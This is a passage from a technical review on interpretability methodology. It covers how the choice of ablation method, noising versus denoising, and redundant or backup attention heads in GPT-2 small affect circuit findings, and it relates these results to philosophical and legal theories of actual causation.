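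"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compares ablation methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. For each component, it divides the loss from optimal ablation by the loss from each other method. It also checks whether each method ranks the components in the same order as counterfactual patching, which it considers the best of the earlier measures when matched prompts are available.

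| Method | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual patches |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

If the argument about spoofing is right, nearly 90% of the damage that zero ablation does to the median component does not come from missing information. The correlation of 0.590 matters more for verdicts, because it means zero ablation and counterfactual patches often identify different components as important.

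Optimal ablation is biased against finding components necessary and toward finding circuits sufficient, because it does the least damage of any total ablation. Li and Janson also use it to search for circuits, fitting a constant for every ablated node by gradient descent. Those constants can't depend on the input, but they can encode facts that hold for the whole task, such as that the answer is a name. Passing the test therefore shows that a circuit is sufficient when combined with constants fitted to help it. The guarantee of least damage also applies only to the loss that the constants minimize, so a researcher who reports logit differences can't rely on it.

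### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies repeated their experiments with a second ablation method and found little difference in the results. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, Li and Subramani found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation. For circuits from one of their two discovery methods, the average necessity score was 0.56 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation. The correlation was lower, at 0.80 to 0.86, for circuits made up of individual neurons. The random-set control in their necessity score probably cancels some of the harm any unnatural replacement value would do.

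*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads in Llama-3.1-8B and reduced performance on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by about 41% when it replaced their activations with zeros and 36% when it used means. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learns from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads made it return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or an activation chosen for each prompt. A method for finding backup heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) was also stable across four replacement rules. Replacement rules are most likely to agree when the effect is this large, and the first study compared only zeros with means.

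Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested a wider range. Their prompts for the language model Pythia-410M contain 200 letters, all B or C, followed by 50 As and a request to choose between "various" and "successful". Neither word is correct. The researchers measured Δ, the change in the logit difference between the two words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150, and searched for small sets of heads that account for it. They gave each set two scores,

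removal = 1 − |Δ with the heads ablated| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|,

where Γ is how far the output moves toward the other condition when the heads receive outputs from that condition.

They then kept the heads fixed and tried eight combinations of replacement rules. For removal they used zeros, means or resampled outputs. For recovery they used means, outputs from a matched prompt, resampled outputs or Gaussian values. The Gaussian values had the same mean and covariance as n stored outputs:

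ã = μ + Σⱼ eⱼ (c(xⱼ) − μ) / √(n − 1), where each eⱼ is a separate draw from a standard normal distribution.

The lowest scores across the eight combinations were as follows.

| Order of the letters | Lowest removal score | Lowest recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The heads had a clear effect under every rule. But the search's targets were a removal score of at least 0.85 and a recovery score of at least 0.70, and for every order of the letters, at least one rule gave a removal score below 0.85. With the Cs first, the removal score was already below 0.85 in the main experiment. The choice of rule therefore affects whether the heads count as responsible if the cutoff is strict, but not if any substantial effect is enough.

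The removal score is less sensitive to the replacement value than most metrics because it compares two conditions, so any constant error that a replacement adds to both cancels out. In the 6-or-4 example, the margins on the two kinds of input differ by 2. Zero ablation makes both margins −5 and mean ablation makes both 0, so the difference is zero either way and both give a perfect removal score.

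Smaller effects can appear under one replacement method and not another. Makou and colleagues extracted separate circuits for words of different frequencies and tested whether the edges found for only one frequency band help most on that band. Under resampling they did, by a statistically significant 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points of accuracy in all five models. The advantage nearly vanished under zero ablation and wasn't significant under mean ablation, so Makou and colleagues attribute it to resampling. Their evidence for this is weak. Under zero ablation, the circuits in the three largest models got at most 0.5% of prompts right, which is too low for an advantage to show. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those three models was about 5 to 7 points, larger than under resampling.

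*Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation partly because the versions of mean ablation it tested often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, some of the sharper contrast under zero ablation could be an artifact. However, the paper treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

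Zero ablation can also make heads look more sufficient than they are. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting models to languages with little training data, found that a Llama model kept much of its accuracy when all heads outside one selected group were set to zero. Removing the selected heads did much less damage than removing the study's main circuit. The study suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference, or that the heads are redundant.

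Even "set the head to zero" can mean two things in code. A transformer places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side, then mixes them by multiplying by a matrix called the output projection. Zeroing a head's slice before the projection removes that head, while zeroing the same slice afterward removes a bit of every head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.057) between the head effects measured with the two versions on a copying task, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Zeroing after the projection is a mistake, but readers can't tell from the scores alone which version the researcher ran.

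### Does the question determine the ablation?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit by itself, because "the ablation partly determines the task". A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all should use zero ablation. One who takes that for granted and only wants to know how the model picks the right name should use mean ablation. In the compiled model, the researcher has to decide whether working out the characters' positions is part of the task.

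The commenter who wrote down the formula for resampling argues instead that a clear enough question has a correct ablation. Zero ablation, for example, is correct for finding out what it would take to reproduce the behavior from scratch. The LessWrong post's authors agreed and replied that this had been their point. Another commenter noted that "mean ablation" isn't fully specified until a dataset is chosen. Averages over ordinary web text would remove the information that a name comes next, much as zeros do, while averages over IOI prompts preserve it. The authors accepted this correction too.

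Researchers still disagree about whether mean ablation has any advantage over resampling besides requiring less compute. The commenter doubts it, while the authors reply that resampling biases the model toward a particular wrong output. Averaging over many resamples answers that objection if the researcher wants E[f(x, y)], since the average converges to it and mean ablation generally doesn't. It wouldn't satisfy Li and Janson, because each resample can still give the later layers misleading information. They want to know how well the model could do without the component's information, and their proof singles out one method for that question.

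So the commenter is right that a precise question can determine the method, but "Is this component necessary?" isn't precise enough. It could be about the component's whole output, its variation or one particular distinction. The constant component from the start of this section is necessary only in the first sense. Miller and colleagues are right about the claims researchers usually make, which don't specify which sense is meant.

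A researcher can also require the verdict to hold for many replacement values instead of choosing one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weight matrices into subcomponents and multiplies each by a mask between 0 and 1. Important subcomponents must keep a mask of 1, and the model's output should stay the same whatever masks the unimportant ones have. Testing every combination is infeasible, so the study draws some masks at random and uses gradient ascent to find others that do as much damage as possible. Formal verification can go further and certify a result for a whole range of values. These tests make it harder to classify a component as unnecessary. In the example, if a mask scales the output of 6, the model switches to the wrong answer as soon as the mask falls below 5/6.

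## What happens to the two tests when components can stand in for one another?

A component can do useful work and still seem unnecessary because another component does the same work. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, examine the problem with a toy transformer in which two attention heads, A₁ and A₂, feed a later component B. Each head outputs 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If x is the sum of their outputs, B can combine them in three ways:

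- AND: B = max(0, x − 1)
- OR: B = min(1, x)
- Sum: B = x, where A₂ outputs 1.5 in the clean run instead of 1

The table gives the value of B in each run and after each intervention on a single head.

| Gate | Clean run | Noising A₁ | Noising A₂ | Corrupted run | Denoising A₁ | Denoising A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

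The results for AND and OR match Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits. Noising or denoising a single head leaves x at 1, which is enough for the OR gate but not for the AND gate. Noising therefore detects the inputs of the AND gate but not the OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Both interventions detect both inputs of the sum, because each head changes B by the same amount regardless of the other.

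A formula from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows how much a test of single heads leaves out. Write Y(K) for the output when the components in K are noised. For two components,

Y(∅) − Y({A₁, A₂}) = [Y(∅) − Y({A₁})] + [Y(∅) − Y({A₂})] + interaction.

For the AND gate this is 1 = 1 + 1 − 1, for the OR gate 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, and for the sum 2.5 = 1 + 1.5 + 0. Noising the heads one at a time counts the effect of the AND gate twice and misses the effect of the OR gate entirely. With more than two components, the formula has an interaction term for every group of two or more.

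Whether a gate counts as AND or OR also depends on which prompt the researcher calls clean. Swapping the two prompts turns noising into denoising and every AND gate into an OR gate. The label therefore describes how the network responds to a particular pair of prompts when a particular one is treated as clean.

### What search algorithms find

Most algorithms that search for circuits use noising, and they handle OR gates in different ways. ACDC goes through a model's edges one by one and permanently removes any edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. At an OR gate, it removes whichever input it tests first, because the output doesn't change, and then has to keep the other. EdgePruning learns a mask for every edge while limiting how many edges it may keep. It also keeps one input, and which one depends on the masks' starting values. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses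 a gradient to estimate each edge's effect while all the other edges are in place, so it finds neither input. With denoising, the same failures occur at AND gates.

Chen and colleagues also work out the fewest edges a circuit needs to get the best possible score on each test. Like Arora and colleagues, they call a circuit complete if removing it from the model destroys the behavior.

| Gate | Edges required for faithfulness | Edges required for completeness |
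|---|---|---|
| AND | All | Any one |
| OR | Any one | All |
| Sum | All | All |

An AND gate works only when all its inputs are present, so a faithful circuit must include them all, although removing any one is enough to break the gate. An OR gate works with any one input and stops only when all of them are removed. A circuit that does as well as possible on both tests must therefore contain every edge of every gate.

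The proof considers one gate at a time and assumes the gate's output feeds directly into the model's output. The result for completeness doesn't carry over to stacked gates. In another example from the paper, B₁ = A₁ AND A₂, B₂ = A₃ OR A₄, and C = B₁ + B₂. The smallest faithful circuit has five of the six edges, as the result predicts, because the OR gate needs only one of its inputs. The result also predicts five edges for completeness, but removing the two edges into C is enough to turn C off, so a complete circuit needs only two.

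### Combining noising and denoising

Because noising misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates, Chen and colleagues run both. They look for a circuit that minimizes the sum of two gaps. The first is between the model's clean output and its output when everything outside the circuit has corrupted activations. The second is between the corrupted output and the output when everything outside the circuit has clean activations. To keep the second gap small, the circuit must contain every input of an OR gate, since a single clean input left outside it would turn the gate on.

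Existing algorithms need few changes to combine the two tests. The modified version of ACDC adds the two effects of removing an edge before comparing the sum with the threshold, and the modified version of EAP adds the two gradient estimates. For EdgePruning, Chen and colleagues learn separate masks for noising and denoising and then average them.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small with IOI and two other tasks, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found with both interventions did more damage than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, while the two kinds were about equally faithful. Circuits found with both interventions also varied less between runs. For IOI circuits of 5,000 edges found by EdgePruning, the average number of edges on which two runs disagreed fell by about 510.

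Comparing the two searches also labels each edge. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to a sum. Chen and colleagues checked the labels by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage, and removing two sum edges did much more damage than removing one.

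The share of each gate depends heavily on the algorithm. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and sum edges. EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR edges, and EdgePruning also found few AND edges, so most of its circuit consisted of sum edges. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the algorithms rank edges, because an AND gate's effect is split among its inputs and each one looks weak. The counts also depend on the labeling method. Weak sum edges get mislabeled if one search returns more edges than the other, so Chen and colleagues give the two circuits roughly equal numbers of edges. But when two sets are the same size, the number of members found only in the first equals the number found only in the second. Matching the sizes therefore pushes the numbers of AND and OR edges together regardless of the model, so the shares are weak evidence of how common redundancy is in GPT-2.

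In the IOI circuit, the inputs of an OR gate almost always come from heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads, which detect repeated patterns, feed one head that suppresses the repeated name. AND gates mostly combine heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates join interchangeable copies.

### Self-repair

Both inputs of an OR gate are active in the clean run, but trained models also contain backups that do little until another component fails. Wang and colleagues found such backups in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for the heads with the largest direct influence on the output after the ablation and called the top eight "backup name movers". Four of these closely resemble name movers, two copy both names about equally, one favors the repeated name, and one favors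 the subject of a clause. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same phenomenon in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and ablated one layer at a time. When they ablated an important attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

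A toy model from the paper shows how this defeats ablation. A component x normally equals the input u, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u), where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

If x is set to 0, the backup f rises from 0 to u and the output stays at u. The direct effect of x, measured with f held at its normal value, is the entire output, but its total effect, measured with f free to change, is zero. Whether x counts as necessary therefore depends on whether the researcher lets f change.

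Running both interventions doesn't solve this problem. Let u be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising x doesn't change the output because f takes over, while denoising x restores the output. The backup f is 0 in both runs, so copying its activation from one to the other has no effect, and both interventions miss it. The backup in an OR gate is easier to find because its clean activation is enough to turn the gate on.

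Later studies measured self-repair in individual heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated GPT-2 small's name movers and compared how much each later head contributed to the logit difference before and after. The two negative name movers, which normally lower the correct name's logit, accounted for 39% of the total repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of ordinary training text. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but ablating them still changed the logits slightly but noticeably.

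### Conditional co-ablation

Finding a dormant backup requires looking at the network after something else has failed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes a score that compares a component's importance before and after the researcher removes a chosen set of primary components, S. Let z₀ be the model's logits when it is intact and z_K its logits with the set K ablated. For a candidate u,

δ(u) = z₀ − z_{u}

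δ(u | S) = z_S − z_{S ∪ {u}}

score(u) = size(δ(u | S)) − size(δ(u)).

The size of a change v is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities p and averaged over prompts:

size(v) = E[Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²], where v̄ = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ.

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities or this size. A component that matters equally before and after the removal scores zero, and a backup scores high. The score can be computed without knowing the right answer, but it doesn't distinguish helping from hurting, so a head that does more harm after the removal also scores high.

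The paper proves that scores taken from the intact network can fail completely. Suppose S supplies a signal q, which is 1 when S is present and 0 when it is ablated. A backup b and an irrelevant component n both have an activation of 1. The logits are

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w,

where w is some change in the logits, and n doesn't appear at all. While q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Ablating b changes nothing, the gradient with respect to b is zero, and both are also true of n. Any score based on a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network must therefore rate b and n the same. Once S is gone, the bracket equals b, so ablating b removes w while ablating n still does nothing.

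When its inputs q and b are 0 or 1, this bracket is an OR gate. Denoising b in a run where both are 0 would reveal it. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only measurements made in the intact network.

A second result explains what the comparison picks up. Write δ(K) = z₀ − z_K for the effect of ablating a set K, and define the interaction of a set T as

I(T) = Σ_{A ⊆ T} (−1)^{|T| − |A|} δ(A).

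For two components, this is their joint effect minus their separate effects, the same interaction term that separated AND from OR. The change in u's effect is then exactly

δ(u | S) − δ(u) = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), summed over every non-empty R ⊆ S.

With three primary heads there are seven such terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Measuring u's effect before and after removing S gives their sum without computing any of them separately. Terms with opposite signs can cancel, so u and S may interact even when the sum is zero.

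### Finding the IOI backups

The main experiment uses the three name movers of GPT-2 small as S. On its single IOI template, the average logit difference is 2.57, and ablating all three name movers lowers it by only 0.28. Ablating the eight backups alone lowers it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, which is 0.72 more than the sum of the two separate drops. The interaction between the two groups is therefore positive, as in an OR gate.

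The paper also reports how much each group of heads contributes directly to the logit difference.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The paper credits the backups with preserving the behavior, but the other heads compensate for slightly more of the loss than the backups do. These other heads include the negative name movers, which *Copy Suppression* had already identified as a large part of the repair. Even with all eleven heads ablated, about half of the original logit difference remains.

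To test the score, the paper used it to rank the 141 heads outside S and computed the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen one of the eight backups ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
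| Growth in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Removing other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for how much they disturbed the output, gave an average AUC of only 0.40, so the score reflects something specific to the name movers. However, the AUC of 0.941 makes the score seem more precise than it is, because there are only eight backups to find, and only four of them are among the score's top eight heads.

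Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their behavior after an ablation, which may favor a score that also uses measurements taken after an ablation. The paper therefore also reports results for a second list of five likely backups, chosen using only measurements from the intact model. Conditional co-ablation still reached 0.983 on that list, compared with 0.444 for single ablations.

Measurements of the intact model can help identify GPT-2's backup heads, even though single ablations barely detect them. Ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output tracks that of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.93 for the original eight backups. The proof doesn't cover this measure because the measure compares heads with each other.

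### Freezing the backups

A high rank doesn't prove that a head carries out the repair. To test this, the researchers ablated the name movers and also froze eight other heads at their outputs in the intact model, so they couldn't respond to the ablation. If these eight heads are responsible for the repair, the logit difference should fall further.

| Frozen heads | Further fall in the logit difference |
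|---|---|
| The eight known backups | 0.57 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.90 |
| Top eight by ablation effect after the removal | 0.03 |
| Top eight by similarity to the name movers' activity | 1.97 |
| Top eight by the best gradient-based score | 1.36 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 |

The backups' response supports the behavior. But the heads chosen by the gradient-based score include none of the known backups, and freezing them does more than twice as much damage as freezing the backups. Either much of the repair happens outside the known backups, or freezing the chosen heads also disrupts something else. The paper therefore treats the amount of damage as evidence that a set of heads matters, not as a measure of how well the set matches the backups.

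The researchers also added the top eight heads to an IOI circuit that lacked backups. To measure incompleteness, they ablated the name movers in both the model and the circuit and took the difference between the resulting falls in logit difference. Adding the eight heads lowered incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. The documented circuit, backups included, scored 0.30. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal gave an even lower score, 0.18, although this ranking is much worse at finding the known backups. A low score can't show that the enlarged circuit is complete by Wang and colleagues' definition, because their criterion compares the logit differences that remain after ablation for every choice of K, while this measure compares only the falls when K is the three name movers.

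The evidence outside IOI is weaker. The score correlated positively with repair measured by freezing in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the researchers ablated four induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by each score. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random ones in every model, 6.7 times as much on average. Heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact models did 6.9 times as much on average, so conditional co-ablation's large advantage on IOI didn't carry over.

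### A search that found no backup

Some behaviors may have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* searched for a backup in four models that had to complete phrases like "The bridge was inspected by the" with a person and phrases like "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing. The study removed the circuit it had found for this behavior and ran the same search on the rest of the model. The best new circuit had a faithfulness of 0.0004. When the study removed only the 20 most important edges, the best new circuit had a faithfulness of 0.056.

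Removing other sets of 20 highly ranked edges did much less damage. Removing the most damaging of these sets left faithfulness at 0.583, so the top 20 aren't just one important set among many. According to the study, its search can't rule out every backup. Redundancy could be spread over many edges, or a search with a different objective or dataset might find it.

Removing so much at once can also hide backups by cutting off their input. In IOI, the heads that suppress the repeated name feed both the name movers and their backups, so a search that first removed the whole main circuit would probably miss the backups. The same could happen in the animacy study even with 20 edges removed, because the connection from the input to the first MLP block is among the most important. The results are good evidence against a second, independent circuit, but weaker evidence against a backup for one stage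 of the circuit, which is what GPT-2 has for IOI.

### Should a circuit include its backups?

Wang and colleagues include the backups in their circuit. In their example of two redundant chains joined by an OR, they want the explanation to include both chains "since these are both used in the model's computation". That reasoning suits an OR gate, where both chains are active and either would have been enough (philosophers call this overdetermination). It is harder to apply to a backup that is inactive until the main component fails, because the intact model doesn't use it. This case is closer to what philosophers call preemption.

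McGrath and colleagues give a reason for leaving backups out. They warn that ranking components by the effect of ablating them doesn't fully reflect how the intact network is organized. A deployed model never undergoes an ablation, so its response to one may reveal little about how it normally works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* argues, by contrast, that an explanation should also cover what happens when the main circuit fails, because someone who studies only the intact model may believe they have removed a behavior when the computation has taken another route.

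A circuit that leaves out the backups can correctly describe what produces the answer on ordinary prompts but omit components that someone would have to remove to prevent it. Researchers who want to disable a behavior therefore need to include the backups, while those who want to know how the model normally produces it can leave out any that are inactive. The IOI backups are active in the intact model, where they contribute 0.57 to the logit difference, more than a fifth of what the name movers contribute. This is some reason to include them even in an account of normal operation.

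Including every backup is also hard in practice, because each larger ablation may activate more of them. With the name movers and all eight known backups ablated, GPT-2 small still has a logit difference of 1.27. Conditional co-ablation limits the search to the backups for a stated set of components.

Even a fixed set of components may not have a single right circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) considers two sets of edges that overlap very little but contribute almost equally to the logits, differing by at most δ for any token. If the correct answer's logit exceeds every other by more than 2δ, switching from one set to the other can't change the model's choice, so both circuits are equally accurate. The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, so it doesn't show how common redundancy is. Makou and colleagues point to a case in Llama-2 7B, where earlier work found several pathways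 writing the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning.

McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility for the output lies with the layer that produces it in the intact network or with the components that compensate when that layer is removed. They suggest using the theory of actual causality, which deals with what caused a particular event.

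## What do theories of causation say when an effect has several sufficient causes?

The theory of actual causality deals with the causes of particular events, such as one patient's cancer, rather than the causes of cancer in general. It starts from the but-for test used in law, under which something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, defines X as a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome occurred and some other value of X would have prevented it. Ablating a single component is a but-for test that tries only one other value, so the component can still be a but-for cause even if the outcome occurs after ablation.

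David Lewis built a philosophical theory of causation on the same idea in 1973. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) quotes his definition, under which an event E depends causally on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers take this theory for granted when they overwrite activations and observe the output.

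In the standard counterexample, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. In the overdetermination version, the rocks hit the bottle at the same time. In the preemption version, Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle had been. The breaking depends on neither throw in either version, since the other rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Yet most people would call both throws causes in the overdetermination version and only Suzy's a cause in the preemption version.

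Lewis accepted that an effect need not depend directly on its cause, and counted a chain of dependences as causation too. This still doesn't make Suzy's throw a cause of the bottle breaking, because the breaking doesn't depend even on her rock hitting the bottle. If her rock had missed, Billy's would have hit the bottle and broken it.

Two small circuits have the same structure as the two versions.

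- OR circuit: Y = A₁ OR A₂, with A₁ = A₂ = 1.
- Backup circuit: Y = P OR B, where B = R AND NOT P. The primary P and the backup's input R are both 1, so the backup B is 0.

P corresponds to Suzy's rock hitting, R to Billy throwing, and B to Billy's rock hitting. Ablating A₁, A₂ or P alone leaves Y at 1.

### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned stove could have started a fire too. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Mackie calls it an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", or INUS condition for short. Formally, A is an INUS condition of an effect E if, for some X and T,

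(A AND X) OR T is necessary and sufficient for E, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone.

X stands for whatever A needs in order to work, and T for all the other ways of producing E. If X or T is missing from the formula, Mackie says that A is "at least" an INUS condition. "INUS condition" describes most components of a language model better than "necessary" or "sufficient" does. For example, a name mover can't produce the right name without the heads that feed it, and other heads can also produce that name.

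According to Mackie, someone who says that A caused E often implies four things: A is at least an INUS condition of E, A was present, X was present, and every alternative in T that doesn't involve A was absent. The last claim fails in the OR circuit because A₂, an alternative to A₁, was present. So A₁ didn't cause Y, and by the same reasoning neither did A₂. Mackie doesn't present the four claims as the full meaning of "cause", and he allows for special cases in which a cause is redundant even in the circumstances.

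In the backup circuit, whether P counts as a cause of Y depends on how one describes the alternative. If the alternative is "B is active", it was absent, so P caused Y. If the alternative is "R is active", it was present and would have been enough for Y without P, so P fails the fourth claim.

Under Richard Wright's test for tort law, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect, or NESS (Wright, 1985, *Causation in Tort Law*, as summarized by Fumerton and Kress, 2001, *Causation and the Law*). In an OR circuit where A₁ = 1 and A₂ = 1 are each sufficient for Y, the set containing only A₁ = 1 is sufficient, and removing A₁ leaves it empty, so A₁ passes the test. A₂ passes for the same reason. The test requires each cause to be necessary only within the chosen set, so it doesn't matter that Y would have occurred anyway.

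The backup circuit is harder because the test doesn't specify what "sufficient" means. P passes, but so does R, because R = 1 also guarantees Y = 1. If P is on, P produces Y, and if P is off, the backup does. R therefore passes even though, like Billy's throw at the bottle, it contributed nothing to the effect.

### Halpern's modified definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed definitions of actual cause in 2001 and 2005 that use structural equations like those of the two circuits. Halpern simplified these definitions in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Let X be a set of variables with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an effect, in a given model and context, if three conditions hold.

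- AC1: X = x and the effect both actually occurred.
- AC2: There are other variables W, with actual values w, and alternative values x′, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at w prevents the effect.
- AC3: No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

With a single variable in X and none in W, AC2 is the but-for test.

In the OR circuit, A₁ is not a cause by itself, because setting it to 0 leaves Y on while A₂, the only other input, keeps its actual value of 1. Setting both inputs to 0 turns Y off, so the pair is the cause, and Halpern calls each input *part* of a cause. In an AND circuit, each input would be a cause by itself. Halpern considers this distinction an advantage of the definition, but grants that one might prefer to call each OR input a cause. If ablating either of two heads alone has no effect but ablating both destroys the behavior, the heads are a joint cause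 in this sense.

In the backup circuit, P is by itself a cause, because Y turns off when P is set to 0 and B is held at its actual value of 0. R is not a cause, because Y stays on whatever the value of R, as long as P is active.

Freezing backups in an experiment corresponds to holding B at 0. In the GPT-2 experiment with frozen heads, the name movers were X and the frozen heads were W. McGrath and colleagues left the question of responsibility open. Halpern's definition favors the layer that normally produces the output over the components that compensate for its removal, at least if those components are dormant. The IOI backups are not fully dormant, so that case also involves some overdetermination.

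The 2001 and 2005 definitions allow W to take values it didn't actually have. If A₂ is set to 0, Y depends on A₁, so each OR input is a cause by itself. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion is similar, since a component passes if it matters after some other set has been removed. Allowing such changes would also make R count as a cause, so the older definitions need an extra condition to exclude it. When W is fixed at its actual values, that condition holds automatically, so Halpern can drop it.

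*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) defends holding variables at their actual values as a way to study causation along one path, by fixing everything off that path. It concedes that this looks ad hoc at first.

What counts as a cause depends on the alternative values x′, just as the result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. In an example from Dyrkolbotn, a full dose of poison is deadly. Jane gives Bob half a dose, Julie gives him a full one, and Bob dies. If Julie could have given him nothing, she alone is a cause and Jane isn't part of one. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, Bob would have survived only if both women had given less, so Jane is part of a joint cause. Dyrkolbotn finds it strange that Jane's status depends on Julie's options.

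Two heads whose outputs are summed and compared with a threshold behave the same way. Suppose one outputs 1, the other outputs 0.5, and the model gives the answer if the total is at least 1. If ablation sets a head's output to zero, only the stronger head is a cause. If ablation halves the output, ablating either head alone leaves the total at 1 or more, but ablating both lowers it to 0.75, so the two heads are a cause only together.

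### When freezing misleads

Freezing can also make a component look necessary when it only counteracts a problem that it caused. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, and the man survives. Holding the poison fixed and removing the antidote would kill him, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival under all three versions of the definition.

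A network could contain the same arrangement. Suppose a head activates a suppressor in a later layer and also writes a signal that cancels the suppressor's effect. Ablating the head alone is harmless, because the suppressor then stays inactive. Ablating it while the suppressor is frozen in its active state ruins the output, so the head looks like a primary component whose backup has been disabled. Halpern avoids this result by excluding abnormal situations, such as poison being given without the antidote that prompted it. For a network, that means asking whether the frozen activations could occur together with the ablated ones, which is similar to the concern about activations outside the normal distribution.

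Whether A₁ counts as a cause by itself also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose the OR circuit has three intermediate neurons: N₁ fires if only A₁ is active, N₂ if only A₂ is active, and N₃ if both are. Y is on if any of them fires, so the circuit gives the same outputs as before. When both inputs are active, only N₃ fires. If we hold N₂ at its actual value of 0 and ablate A₁, N₃ turns off and N₂ can't replace it, so Y turns off and A₁ counts as a cause by itself. Halpern describes the same construction for a forest fire started by lightning and a dropped match. He regards the change as reasonable because a modeler who includes these extra variables is interested in how the fire came about. Dividing a neural network into finer components can therefore turn a joint cause into separate ones.

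Halpern proves that finding a suitable W is NP-complete even for a single candidate, so no efficient general method is known. With GPT-2 small's 144 heads as the variables, there are about 10⁴³ possible choices of W for each head. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) uses approximate searches that keep only the most promising candidates at each step. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) computes exact causes of a network's predictions, but its variables are input features (up to 28 per model) rather than internal components. In 68.7% of its test cases, the prediction had more than one minimal cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) averages over many choices of W instead of looking for one that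 works. The resulting graded score can be estimated by sampling, though sampling may miss a dependence that only a few choices of W reveal.

### Adding a sufficiency clause

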